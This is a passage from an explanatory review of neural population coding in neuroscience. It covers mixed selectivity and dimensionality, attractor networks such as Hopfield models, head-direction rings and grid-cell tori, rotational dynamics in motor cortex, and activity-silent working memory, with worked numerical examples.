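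They could decode the first picture, the second picture and the kind of test from this population. They then altered the data to remove each neuron's selectivity for one of these. For the kind of test, they made each neuron's average activity the same for recognition and recall. With enough neurons, they could still decode the kind of test. This could happen with a hypothetical cell that fires at 20 spikes per second for picture A in recognition and 10 in recall, and does the reverse for picture B. The cell has no preference between the tests, because its average is 15 for both, but once the picture is known from other cells, its rate shows which test is coming.

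Dimensionality is hard to measure because noise makes almost any recording look high-dimensional if one simply counts directions. Rigotti and colleagues instead estimated how many groupings of the conditions a linear decoder could learn. They tested each decoder on trials it had not been fitted to, which ruled out groupings that depended on accidents of the noise. The number of learnable groupings grows exponentially with dimensionality, so they could calculate the dimensionality from that number. It was close to the maximum that 24 conditions allow.

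When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, but the analysis could still identify both pictures with high accuracy. This counts against the possibility, raised by Fusi and colleagues, that the animals had simply missed or forgotten a picture. Only the nonlinear part of the cells' responses had changed. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it links the animals' success to the *format* of the information rather than just its presence. Fusi and colleagues report a similar collapse in the frontal cortex of rodents.

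### What high dimensionality costs

Tye and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear mixing makes it harder to apply old learning to new situations. In an extreme case, there are four cells, and each fires in only one of the four combinations of shape and rule. A linear decoder can produce all 16 groupings by giving positive weights to the appropriate cells. But if a decoder is fitted to distinguish circles from squares using only trials under rule 0, two of the cells never fire, so the fit provides no basis for setting their weights. Only those two cells fire under rule 1, so the decoder performs at chance there. With two pure cells instead, the decoder would learn to use the S cell and work equally well under both rules.

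Cross-condition generalisation measures whether a variable changes the activity in much the same direction in every condition. Researchers fit a linear decoder on some conditions and measure its accuracy on others that were left out of the fit. Ordinary tests of a decoder also use new trials, but from conditions included in the fit. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the measure to artificial networks and describes the procedure for eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each split, researchers fit the decoder on three conditions from each group and test whether it correctly classifies the remaining two. If it does, the variable that defines the split has what researchers call an abstract representation.

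In a 2020 study, Silvia Bernardi, Fusi and colleagues applied this measure to recordings from monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four pictures on each trial and had to either hold or release a button. The correct response depended on the picture and on which of two contexts applied, which made eight conditions. The context switched from time to time without any signal. According to a summary in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019; corresponding author Marcus Benna), the hippocampus and two areas of the frontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, all represented several variables at once in a form that generalised. Nothing on the screen indicated the context, and the monkeys had to infer it from the outcomes of earlier trials, so visual similarity between the conditions cannot explain why a decoder for context generalised.

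A population can therefore have some of both advantages. In the table above, a decoder that learns shape under rule 0 relies on the S cell and still works under rule 1, while the conjunction cell makes XOR possible. The geometry is a square with one corner bent upwards. The decoder still generalises if the bend is small compared with the sides, but XOR becomes unreliable if the bend is too small compared with the noise.

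A variable can also be decodable from an animal's neural activity even when the decoder does not generalise. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, two monkeys performed the same task, in which a visual cue indicated the rule. Shortly after the cue appeared, the rule was decodable in the first monkey, but the rule decoder generalised only at chance, while a decoder for the cue's shape did generalise. In the second monkey, the rule decoder generalised best and the shape decoder was at chance. One interpretation is that the first monkey relied on individual cues, while the second grouped cues that indicated the same rule. Measuring only how well the rule could be decoded would not have revealed this difference.

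Some evidence also comes from intervention. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency stimulation, used to interfere with signals from the cerebellum, raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement and reduced cross-condition generalisation. These changes are in the direction the trade-off predicts, although the stimulation may have disturbed the cortex in several ways at once.

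### Dimensionality falls as a rule becomes familiar

If high dimensionality is useful for learning any rule and low dimensionality for applying a known one, the balance should change with experience. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested this by recording neural activity in two macaques, starting with the first session in which they met an XOR rule. On each trial, a monkey saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). Only blue with a square or green with a diamond brought a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, but as they learned, they increasingly ended trials that would bring no reward by looking away.

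Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in monkeys learning a rule. Early in learning, the cells mixed colour, shape and their combination (XOR) almost at random, and a linear decoder could recover all three. Later the decoder became worse at recovering colour and shape, but not XOR. It also became worse at recovering the shape's width, which had never mattered for the reward. Average decoding accuracy over the 35 ways of dividing the conditions fell, and the share of variation along the strongest direction rose from 47 to 58 per cent. When the monkeys then met the same rule with new stimuli, activity for the old and new stimuli came to lie along a shared axis.

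A cell that responds only to the rewarded combinations is nonlinear with respect to colour and shape. But if every cell did this, the four conditions would collapse into two points on a line, one for "reward" and one for "no reward". So nonlinear mixing is necessary for the highest dimensionality but doesn't guarantee it.

This result complicates Fusi and colleagues' prediction that, in tasks with several variables, the brain areas that cause behaviour will have the highest dimensionality. Here dimensionality fell while behaviour improved. The monkeys in Rigotti's analysis had also had long training, but their prefrontal activity was still high-dimensional. They had to remember twelve sequences for two different tests, and no single yes-or-no variable would have been enough. Dimensionality therefore seems to depend on the demands of the task as well as the amount of practice. Wójcik and colleagues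 moved their electrodes between sessions, so they compared different samples of neurons at each stage and could not watch the same neurons change.

A similar change can happen within a single trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Prefrontal activity first carried the numbers together with details such as their order, then shifted to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that generalised to new pairs.

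### Reliability under noise

Mixing also affects how often noise causes mistakes. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes for stimuli that have K features, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each cell responds to one particular combination of O feature values. Order 1 is pure selectivity, and in a code of order K every stimulus has its own cell. They defined the energy P of a response as the sum of the squared firing rates, and Δ as the distance between the two most similar responses. They then derived

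Δ² / P = 2O / K

For the same energy, more mixing puts the responses further apart, so it takes more noise to turn one into another.

If the two features are shape and rule, the pure code has four cells, one each for circle, square, rule 0 and rule 1, and two fire at any time. The fully mixed code has one cell for each combination of shape and rule, and only one fires at any time. Suppose this cell fires at four times the standard deviation of the noise. With the same energy, each active cell in the pure code can fire at only 2.8 times the standard deviation. Johnston and colleagues' formula then gives an error rate of about 4.5 per cent of trials for the pure code and 0.7 per cent for the mixed one. With more features and less noise, their pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed codes.

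Codes that mix more features need more cells. Six features with ten values each need 60 cells in a pure code, 1,500 if each cell combines two features, and a million in a fully mixed code. Living cells use energy even when they are silent, so Johnston and colleagues repeated the comparison with this energy use included. Some mixing was still better over a wide range of conditions, but pure codes did better when energy was scarce and features had many values. A fully mixed code also places every response equally far from every other, so an error is as likely to turn a tilt of 90 degrees into 180 as into 100. Less mixed codes did better when energy was low and large errors counted for more than small ones.

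The fully mixed code is also the one that failed to generalise from rule 0 to rule 1. Its responses are all equally far apart, which protects them against noise but also removes any similarity that a decoder could use in a new condition.

Johnston and colleagues found nonlinear mixing in recordings even where it gave no useful advantage to a linear decoder, and suggested that the brain uses it for reliability. But mixing may also appear without serving any purpose, so a count of mixed cells can't by itself establish that the mixing is useful. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9 per cent of the units in a simulated network with random connections showed mixing. Random wiring doesn't seem to fully explain mixing in the brain, since Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*,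 found that simple random models only partly accounted for the mixed selectivity in monkey prefrontal recordings.

### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

Most of this evidence depends on decoders, which can succeed whether or not the brain uses the information. Fusi and colleagues partly address this objection by counting only what a linear decoder can recover. This limits the claim to information that one further processing step could use, rather than all the information present.

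The mixed view also adds to the reply to Brette that downstream neurons need only suitable connections, not knowledge of a code. Tye and colleagues explain that an animal could learn a new task by adjusting the connections to a downstream neuron with a simple error-correcting rule, without changing the mixed population. High dimensionality makes it likely that suitable connections exist. But this shows only that the brain could use the population this way.

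Error trials are better evidence that it does. This evidence comes from mice as well as from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine two cues by an XOR rule to decide which way to turn. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less XOR information when the mice chose wrongly than when they chose correctly, even though the cues were the same. The mice completed incorrect trials with similar timing, so they probably hadn't stopped paying attention. The differences in V1 and one other visual area were smaller.

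These results are correlational. A lapse elsewhere in the brain could both disrupt the mixed activity and cause the wrong choice, even if the choice depended on other cells. Fusi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a moderate dose of amphetamine increased the separation of prefrontal activity patterns and a higher dose reversed the effect, but amphetamine affects much more than mixed selectivity. A decisive test would disrupt only the nonlinear part of the activity and leave the information about each cue intact. If the view is right, the animal should then fail at XOR but still succeed at tasks that depend on only one cue. Such a test would provide causal evidence about mixed populations, as Salzman, Britten and Newsome's work did for motion-sensitive cells.

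## The view that representations are attractors, subspaces and trajectories

In 2021, the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer contrasted two ways of explaining thought. They named the Sherringtonian view after Charles Sherrington, who worked out the circuits behind reflexes, and the Hopfieldian view after John Hopfield, a physicist who showed how a network of simple units can store memories. Sherringtonians explain behaviour by particular neurons and their connections, while Hopfieldians explain it by the states a population of neurons can occupy and by movement within or between spaces of these states.

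Suppose a monkey watches drifting dots and decides which way most of them are moving. In a Sherringtonian explanation, cells in the middle temporal area signal motion to cells in the parietal cortex, whose firing rises steadily as they add up the evidence, until it reaches a threshold. But many parietal cells don't show this steady rise, although it appears when researchers combine the activity of many cells. A Hopfieldian would say that the population's state moves along a direction in state space that corresponds to the evidence, and would treat each cell's contribution to that movement as secondary.

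Barack and Krakauer accept that neurons produce the population's activity, but they argue that a Hopfieldian explanation starts with that activity and uses the wiring to explain how it arises. Similarly, a ball's speed and hardness explain why it broke a window, and its molecules explain why it was hard.

Barack and Krakauer keep the concept of representation, but they demand more of a representation than most neuroscientists do. It must have content, meaning that it is about something. It must be evaluable, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate, and detachable, so that it can occur when the thing it is about is absent. The system must also produce it and use it. Cells in the inferotemporal cortex that respond to pictures of aeroplanes don't yet meet this standard. The same activity in someone planning a trip or describing last year's holiday would be better evidence.

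Barack and Krakauer also argue that a Sherringtonian can assign content only to single cells, and would therefore need a dedicated cell for a thought such as "snow is white". This is unfair to most encoding theorists, who have long accepted population codes, as they acknowledge. A better argument is that the path of a population through state space looks much the same whichever of its neurons the experimenter records. If so, an explanation in terms of particular cells includes details that make no difference to the result.

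### How connections move the population

The standard model of a network's dynamics is

τ dr/dt = −r + f(Wr + Bu)

Here r is the list of firing rates, one per neuron, so it is the population's position in state space. Its rate of change, dr/dt, is how fast and in what direction that position is moving.

W is a table of connection strengths. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of neuron j on neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The vector u contains the inputs from outside the network, such as a signal that the head is turning, and B gives the strength of each input to each neuron. Wr + Bu is the total input to each neuron. The function f converts this input into a firing rate, which is usually zero below some threshold and levels off when the input is very strong.

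The term −r makes activity fade when nothing sustains it. The time constant τ sets how quickly this happens. A cell with no input falls to 37 per cent of its starting rate after a time τ. The model leaves out individual spikes and much else about real neurons. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* gives a more general form, τ dr/dt = h(r) + u, which researchers apply to the motor cortex. Here h can be any rule by which the present state changes itself.

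In this model, the effect of an input depends on the network's current state as well as the input. Mante and colleagues used this to explain how the same stimulus can lead to different decisions under different rules. The model also clarifies how the two kinds of explanation are related, since a Sherringtonian studies W and a Hopfieldian studies the movement that W produces.

### Points, lines and rings

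A fixed point is a state at which dr/dt is zero, so activity that starts there stays there. It is a point attractor if activity also returns to it after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at a point attractor, while a pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point that is not an attractor.

Hopfield showed in 1982 how a network could use point attractors as memories. In a common version of his model, each unit s is either on (+1) or off (−1). The units update one at a time, each switching on if its weighted input is positive and off if it is negative. Hopfield defined an energy for every state of the network:

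E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum runs over all i and j that differ, so it counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for this. Energy is low when units with a positive connection are in the same state and units with a negative connection are in different states.

To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1), one sets the weight between the first two units to 1, because they agree, and the other two weights to −1. The stored pattern has an energy of −3. If a disturbance switches the first unit off, the energy rises to 1. That unit receives an input of 2 from the others, so it switches back on when it updates, and the energy returns to −3. Whenever an update switches a unit, the energy falls by twice the size of the unit's input. The energy of a finite network can't keep falling for ever, so the network must come to rest. This argument requires each connection to have the same strength in both directions,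 which real synapses need not have.

A network can store several patterns if its weights are the sum of the weights that would store each one. Hopfield estimated that N units could hold about 0.15N patterns before errors became severe. The network can often recover a whole pattern from part of it.

Separate points suit a fixed set of memories, but an angle or a distance can take any value in a range. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. The simplest example has two neurons, A and B, with no outside input and a function f that leaves its input unchanged. All four weights are 0.5, including each cell's connection to itself. The network equation becomes

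τ dA/dt = −A + 0.5A + 0.5B = 0.5(B − A)

τ dB/dt = −B + 0.5A + 0.5B = 0.5(A − B)

The two right-hand sides add up to zero, so the sum of the rates never changes. Subtracting one from the other shows that the difference, A − B, shrinks to 37 per cent of its value in each time τ. If both cells are silent and a brief input sets their rates to (10, 0), the activity changes as follows.

| Time since the kick | A | B | Sum | Difference |
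|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| τ | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2τ | 5.7 | 4.3 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 3τ | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10 | 0.5 |

The network settles at (5, 5) and stays there. If a second input adds 4 to A, the network settles at (7, 7), so it keeps a running total of its inputs. A disturbance that adds 3 to A and subtracts 3 from B does not change the sum, and the activity returns to where it was. Neither cell could keep the total by itself, because its connection to itself makes up for only half of the leak and its activity would decay to zero without the other cell.

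This memory depends on accurate weights. If they were all 0.49 and τ were 20 milliseconds, the sum would decay to 37 per cent of its starting value in one second. At 0.51 it would grow nearly threefold in the same time. In real circuits, an approximation may be enough, such as a row of states along which activity drifts slowly.

In a ring attractor, the fixed points form a closed loop. Models of head direction arrange cells by preferred direction and connect them so that cells with similar preferences excite one another while others inhibit one another. A group of neighbouring cells then keeps itself active without outside input. This activity is equally stable anywhere on the ring, and a signal that the head is turning moves it round. A network in which f passes on its input unchanged can't form a ring attractor, because its fixed points form a flat set such as a point, line or plane.

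Many other connection patterns would produce tuned cells, so a tuning curve can't establish that an attractor exists. But Khona and Fiete (2021) argue in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that neuroscientists can now claim rigorously that the brain builds and uses attractor networks. The best evidence is for networks that represent direction and position in rodents.

### Head direction in sleeping mice

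Chaudhuri and colleagues found the ring they reported in 2019 in recordings from the anterodorsal thalamus of mice foraging and sleeping. They counted each cell's spikes in intervals of about a tenth of a second, so each interval gave one point in state space. To find the shape of the cloud of points, they placed a ball around every point and gradually enlarged them all. Small gaps between points close almost immediately, but the hole in the middle of a ring stays open over a wide range of ball sizes.

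They then fitted a curve to the ring and used the distance along it to estimate an angle, without using the animal's behaviour or any tuning curve. The estimate closely matched the head direction recorded by a camera. They needed the camera data only to decide which point was zero and which direction was clockwise. This partly answers Brette's complaint that only an outside observer knows what neural activity corresponds to. The activity itself has a circular structure, although that structure does not show that the activity concerns the head.

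In waking animals, cells tuned to head direction would trace a ring even if they had no connections with each other, so the ring alone isn't enough to establish an attractor. Recordings during sleep distinguish tuning from an attractor because the head stays still and the usual sensory signals are absent.

During rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the ring remained almost unchanged. The state moved around it at random, typically by 13 to 21 degrees in a tenth of a second, depending on the mouse, and did not tend to settle at particular positions. When the state strayed off the ring, it moved back towards it on average. These findings all fit a ring attractor. The random movement was 20 to 50 times greater than Chaudhuri and colleagues expected from independent noise in each cell, so they inferred that an input was pushing the state along the ring, as a signal about turning would in a waking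 animal.

In other stages of sleep, the activity formed a cone. Position around the cone still corresponded to head direction, and position along its length corresponded to the overall level of firing. The attractor therefore doesn't always hold the population's activity on a single ring. The recordings also couldn't establish whether the thalamus sustains the ring on its own or depends on loops through other areas.

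Activity that moves around the ring while the head is still is a good candidate for Barack and Krakauer's detachable representation. There is weaker evidence that the representation can be inaccurate. In one waking mouse, the angle on the ring explained about 94 per cent of the variation that the cells shared, while the head angle measured by the camera explained only about 75 per cent. The brain's estimate may have differed from the true direction, but the gap may also have arisen because the estimate anticipated the next movement or because the camera was slightly wrong.

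### Why grid cells form a torus

Encoding theorists explain the ring by saying that the activity copies the shape of what it represents. This explanation works less well for grid cells, which are found in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places on the floor, which form a grid of equilateral triangles. Cells in the same module share the spacing and orientation of this pattern, but each cell's pattern is shifted by a different amount.

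If the grid spacing is 50 centimetres and a rat walks that distance along one line of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its original firing rate, so the population's state has gone round a loop. Walking along another line, at 60 degrees to the first, takes the state round a different loop. Together the two loops form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The floor has no such loops, so the torus can't simply be a copy of the room.

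In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats as they explored a square box and a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and as they slept. They identified six modules of grid cells. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The population activity of each module had these features when the rats were in the box, and the features were clearer than in any of 1,000 sets of shuffled data.

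The track distorted the triangular patterns of individual cells, but not the torus. Cells also kept roughly the same positions on the torus. If a full circuit in each direction is 360 degrees, a cell's preferred position moved by about 32 degrees between the box and the track, compared with 136 degrees in shuffled data. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted firing in the box better than the rat's actual position did.

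Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. It disappeared in both sleep states in one module, which had only 72 suitable cells. Another module showed no torus in slow-wave sleep until they analysed only the cells that tend to fire in bursts.

The sleep results matter most here too, because cells that merely received suitable inputs from elsewhere could produce a torus while the rat explored. Earlier work found that correlations among cells in the hippocampus, a likely source of such inputs, change during sleep. Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict that the torus will persist despite this change, but they don't exclude a contribution from these inputs. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* adds support by reporting a torus in mice that ran on a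 wheel with their heads fixed. The mice moved in only one dimension, so their movement couldn't have produced the torus's second dimension.

The shape of the activity is a less certain guide to how the cells are connected, and finding a torus can't settle the question. In the simulations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, cells whose connections formed a one-dimensional attractor still produced activity on a torus. Spike timing may also contribute to the torus. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) shifted recorded spikes by random amounts. Shifts of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but had little effect on the triangular maps of single cells. The researchers concluded that brain rhythms play a key role in producing the torus. These results don't rule out an attractor.

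### Preparing a movement without making it

An attractor helps to hold a value steady, but an arm movement requires activity that changes quickly and in the right order. Many cells in the motor cortex also become active while a monkey is still waiting for the signal to reach. If these cells help to drive the muscles, it isn't obvious why the arm stays still.

One explanation is that preparation is a form of the activity that causes movement, but too weak to cross some threshold. In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues proposed instead that the changes during preparation cancel out. Suppose a muscle receives the sum of two cells' firing rates and is at rest when both fire at 20 spikes per second, a total of 40. The cells change to (30, 10) to prepare one reach and to (10, 30) to prepare another. Both pairs still total 40, so the signal to the muscle doesn't change. When the cells change to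 (30, 30), the total rises to 60 and the muscle contracts.

If w lists the weights with which the cells affect the output, a change Δr in their rates has no direct effect on the output when w·Δr = 0. These changes make up the output-null subspace, and directions that do affect the output are called output-potent. The null subspace is usually large because there are far more neurons than muscles. With 100 neurons and ten muscles, it has at least 90 dimensions.

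In Kaufman's recordings, preparatory changes in the motor cortex largely cancelled out in the estimated signal to the muscles. A similar cancellation seemed to limit how much preparatory activity the premotor cortex passed on to the primary motor cortex. Such tests have to allow for the size of the null subspace, because in the example with 100 neurons, a change in a random direction would be about 90 per cent null by chance.

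Preparatory activity in the null subspace is useful only if it affects something later. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space*, a 2024 review, describes output-null activity as essential to the computation even though it doesn't directly drive the output. In the network equation, the present state helps determine the next one, so (30, 10) and (10, 30) can lead to different movements. Kaufman's explanation may not apply throughout the brain. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* reports recordings from an area that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Cells that were more active during preparation also tended to be more active during the eye movement, with correlations of 0.55 in one monkey and 0.17 in another. This is closer to the older idea that preparatory activity is a weaker form of movement activity.

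### Rotations during a reach

Once the reach begins, the firing of single cells in the motor cortex is hard to interpret. A cell's firing rate may rise, fall and rise again, and its preferred reach during preparation poorly predicts its preferred reach during movement. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a simple rule at the population level could explain this variety.

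They recorded 469 neurons one at a time in four monkeys, and another 364 units with arrays of electrodes in two of the same animals. This made nine data sets, each with between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. The monkeys prepared each reach during a delay and moved after a signal. Churchland and colleagues averaged the activity for each kind of reach and kept the six directions in state space with the most variation. They then looked for rotation, which in two dimensions follows the rule

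dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

Here x and y are positions along two directions in state space, and ω is the speed of rotation. A state at (1, 0) moves towards positive y. The motion is always at right angles to the line joining the state to the centre, so the state goes round in a circle. Hopfield's network could never do this, because its energy falls whenever its state changes, and returning to the starting state would mean returning to the starting energy.

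The activity did rotate, for about one to one and a half cycles, and in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The state at the end of preparation determined where each rotation began. On average, the plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the data, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent.

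Churchland and colleagues ran the same analysis on simulated cells tuned to the hand's velocity, simulated cells that responded to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, and recorded muscle activity. None showed consistent rotations. When the monkeys reached faster, the rotation became larger but no faster, although most theories of the motor cortex predict that activity unfolds more quickly during faster reaches.

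They also showed that adding two rotations, one fast and one slow, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The size and starting point of each rotation could vary from reach to reach, so a good fit was fairly easy to achieve. The result shows only that rotations could generate the muscle activity.

Churchland and colleagues hoped this approach would end the argument over what single cells in the motor cortex represent. Barack and Krakauer, by contrast, count the activity that prepares a reach as a representation, because it can occur before the movement and the system uses it to control the arm. They think the rotation that follows only carries out the plan and has no content of its own. On their view, the same population can therefore go from a representational state to a non-representational one in half a second.

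### Can simpler responses produce rotations?

Suppose cell A starts firing at 10 spikes per second, cell B joins in, A stops and then B stops. The state goes from (0, 0) to (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 10) and back to (0, 0). This path is a loop, although neither cell need influence the other. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* raises this objection to Churchland's work, arguing that rotations appear whenever cells peak in the same order across conditions and that even arbitrary simulated responses can produce them.

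Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*, found in simulations that ordinary velocity tuning could also produce rotation in the population's activity if cells had different delays between their activity and the movement. The absence of rotation in Churchland's simulated velocity cells was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed.

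Michaels and colleagues also devised a test to distinguish the explanations. Separately for each neuron, they shuffled which response went with which reach, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. If a rotation comes only from the order in which cells fire, the shuffling should make little difference, but if the state at one moment determines the next, it should disrupt the rotation. The shuffling had little effect on the rotations from velocity tuning, whereas those in the real recordings depended on the original pairing of responses and reaches. This is a good answer to the claim that delayed velocity tuning explains the data. It also shows that a picture of a rotation is poor evidence of dynamics without such a test.

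The cause of the rotations is not settled. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity that cross the cortex and make cells fire in sequence. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, and in the movement of the arm. A purely rotational model explained 51 per cent of the variation in the somatosensory cortex's dynamics and 39 per cent in the arm's. The rotations in the motor cortex may therefore arise from a loop that also includes the arm and its sensory signals.

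Churchland and colleagues had pointed out that feedback from the moving arm can't explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the rotation, because the hand hasn't moved yet. Feedback can shape what comes later, and signals from other brain areas could contribute throughout. Recording cells with complicated responses doesn't automatically produce rotation. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching*, found different dynamics in the two areas, even though cells in both show preparatory activity before movements and complex responses during them. The evidence that the population's path during a reach follows an orderly rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that the motor cortex produces that path by itself.

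## The view that representations are stored structure activated by context

A Hopfield network that has stored three patterns can settle into only one of them at a time. On the attractor view, it represents the pattern it is in, while on the stored-structure view it represents all three, because its connections would take it to any of them from a suitable starting point. People often talk about knowledge this way. Someone asleep still knows that Paris is the capital of France, although she isn't thinking about it.

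On the stored-structure view, representations lie in the connections, W, of the network equation from the previous section, rather than in the activity, r, as on the attractor view. They also lie in the temporary state of the synapses and the excitability of each cell (how readily it fires in response to input), which the equation leaves out. The connections, synaptic state and excitability make up the network's latent structure. The activity at any moment results from the latent structure, the stimulus and the context together.

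Suppose a cell fires only when its total input is above 10. A picture supplies 6, through a connection that learning has strengthened, and a familiar room supplies 5. The cell is silent for the picture alone and for the room alone, but fires when the animal sees the picture in the room. In an animal that has never learned about the picture, the picture might supply only 1, and the cell would be silent in all three cases. An experimenter who showed the picture only in other rooms would find the cell silent in both animals, so silence is poor evidence that a representation is absent.

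Neuroscientists broadly agree that lasting memories depend on connections between neurons. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues used light to stimulate nerve fibres running to the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, in rats. They paired the light with electric shocks until the rats feared the stimulation alone. Light pulses in a pattern that weakens synapses then removed the fear response, and pulses in a pattern that strengthens synapses restored it. Researchers disagree more about whether stored structure also holds information for just a few seconds, and whether it should be called a "representation".

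### A memory that survives a pause in firing

Working memory keeps information available for a few seconds, as when someone remembers a phone number before dialling it. The traditional explanation is that neurons keep firing throughout that time. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (Curtis and Sprague, 2021) reviews the classic evidence, which comes from monkeys that had to remember where a target had appeared. Some prefrontal cells fired for the whole delay of three or six seconds, each mainly for one or two target positions. Their firing was weaker before the monkey made a mistake.

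In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that a memory could survive without this firing. When a spike reaches a synapse, it releases a chemical transmitter with some probability, u. The spike also lets calcium into the nerve ending, and the leftover calcium makes release more likely next time. In a simplified version of their model, u is 0.2 at rest, and each spike closes a fifth of the gap between u and 1. Six spikes in quick succession raise u to about 0.8. If the cell then stops firing, the excess fades with a time constant of 1.5 seconds:

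u(t) = 0.2 + 0.6 e^(−t/1.5)

After one second, u is about 0.51. Suppose that the cells that fired for the remembered item connect mainly to one another, and that an input now makes every cell in the network fire once. The primed synapses release transmitter about 2.5 times as often as the others (0.51 against 0.2), so the cells for the remembered item excite one another more strongly and can start firing together again. The input was the same for every cell, so the information about the item must have come from the synapses. (Spikes also use up transmitter, but in the model the supply recovers almost completely within a second.)

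The ratio falls to 1.4 after three seconds and 1.1 after five, so a longer memory needs refreshing. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* explains that the cells might reactivate spontaneously during the delay, which would prime their synapses again. The paper uses a version of the model to explain how people might remember the position of a target they had not consciously seen.

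Dean Buonomano and Wolfgang Maass argued more generally in 2009 that a network's response to a stimulus depends on both its active state, which is its current firing, and its hidden state, which includes temporary changes in its synapses. For example, suppose a tone makes a cell in the simplified model fire once, raising u from 0.2 to 0.36. If the tone repeats after a tenth of a second, the release probability is still 0.35, but after a full second it has fallen to 0.28. The second response therefore depends on the interval between the tones, so the network can distinguish intervals without a separate clock.

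### Pinging the brain

A silent memory produces no firing to record, so experimenters have to stimulate the network and see how it responds. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (2015) describes an early result in which the same neutral stimulus triggered different patterns of prefrontal activity in monkeys depending on what they were remembering.

In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (2017), Wolff, Jochim and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to apply the same idea to people. EEG measures scalp voltages produced by the combined activity of very many neurons. They compared the method to sonar, in which the echo of a known sound pulse carries information about an unseen object.

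Wolff and colleagues showed thirty people two striped patterns with different tilts, then cued the one that would be tested, so participants could forget the other. During the delay, the researchers flashed a high-contrast shape unrelated to the task (the "ping"). They could decode the tilt of the cued pattern, but not of the other, from the brain's response between about 150 and 400 milliseconds after the ping. Participants also remembered the tilt more precisely on trials where the decoding was better. The ping didn't seem to replay the original activity, because a decoder fitted to the response to the patterns failed on the response to the ping.

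In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which one would be tested first. The pattern they would need later could soon no longer be decoded from the EEG, although the other still could. A ping during the delay nevertheless revealed both. Wolff and colleagues concluded that people can hold an unattended memory in a hidden state, for instance in their synapses.

### The case for persistent firing

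A memory that researchers can't decode from scalp recordings may still be active in the brain. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed Wolff's data and found that the strength of the alpha rhythm (about 8 to 12 cycles per second) carried information about the unattended pattern throughout the delay, but not about patterns that people were free to forget. In the recording sessions with the best decoding early in the delay, they could also decode the unattended pattern from the ordinary voltage just before the ping. The memory therefore seems to have been weakly active rather than silent.

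Barbosa and colleagues offer two explanations of why the ping helped. It made the EEG less variable from trial to trial, which could make a weak signal easier to decode. It might also have pushed activity already near an attractor more firmly into it. When they simulated a truly silent memory, variability increased because the input revived the memory on only some trials. They found a significant link between low variability and good decoding only in data from an earlier experiment, which Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) describe in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*. In *Correction*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew a claim that pings revived memories only in sessions with an active code, but kept the main decoding result.

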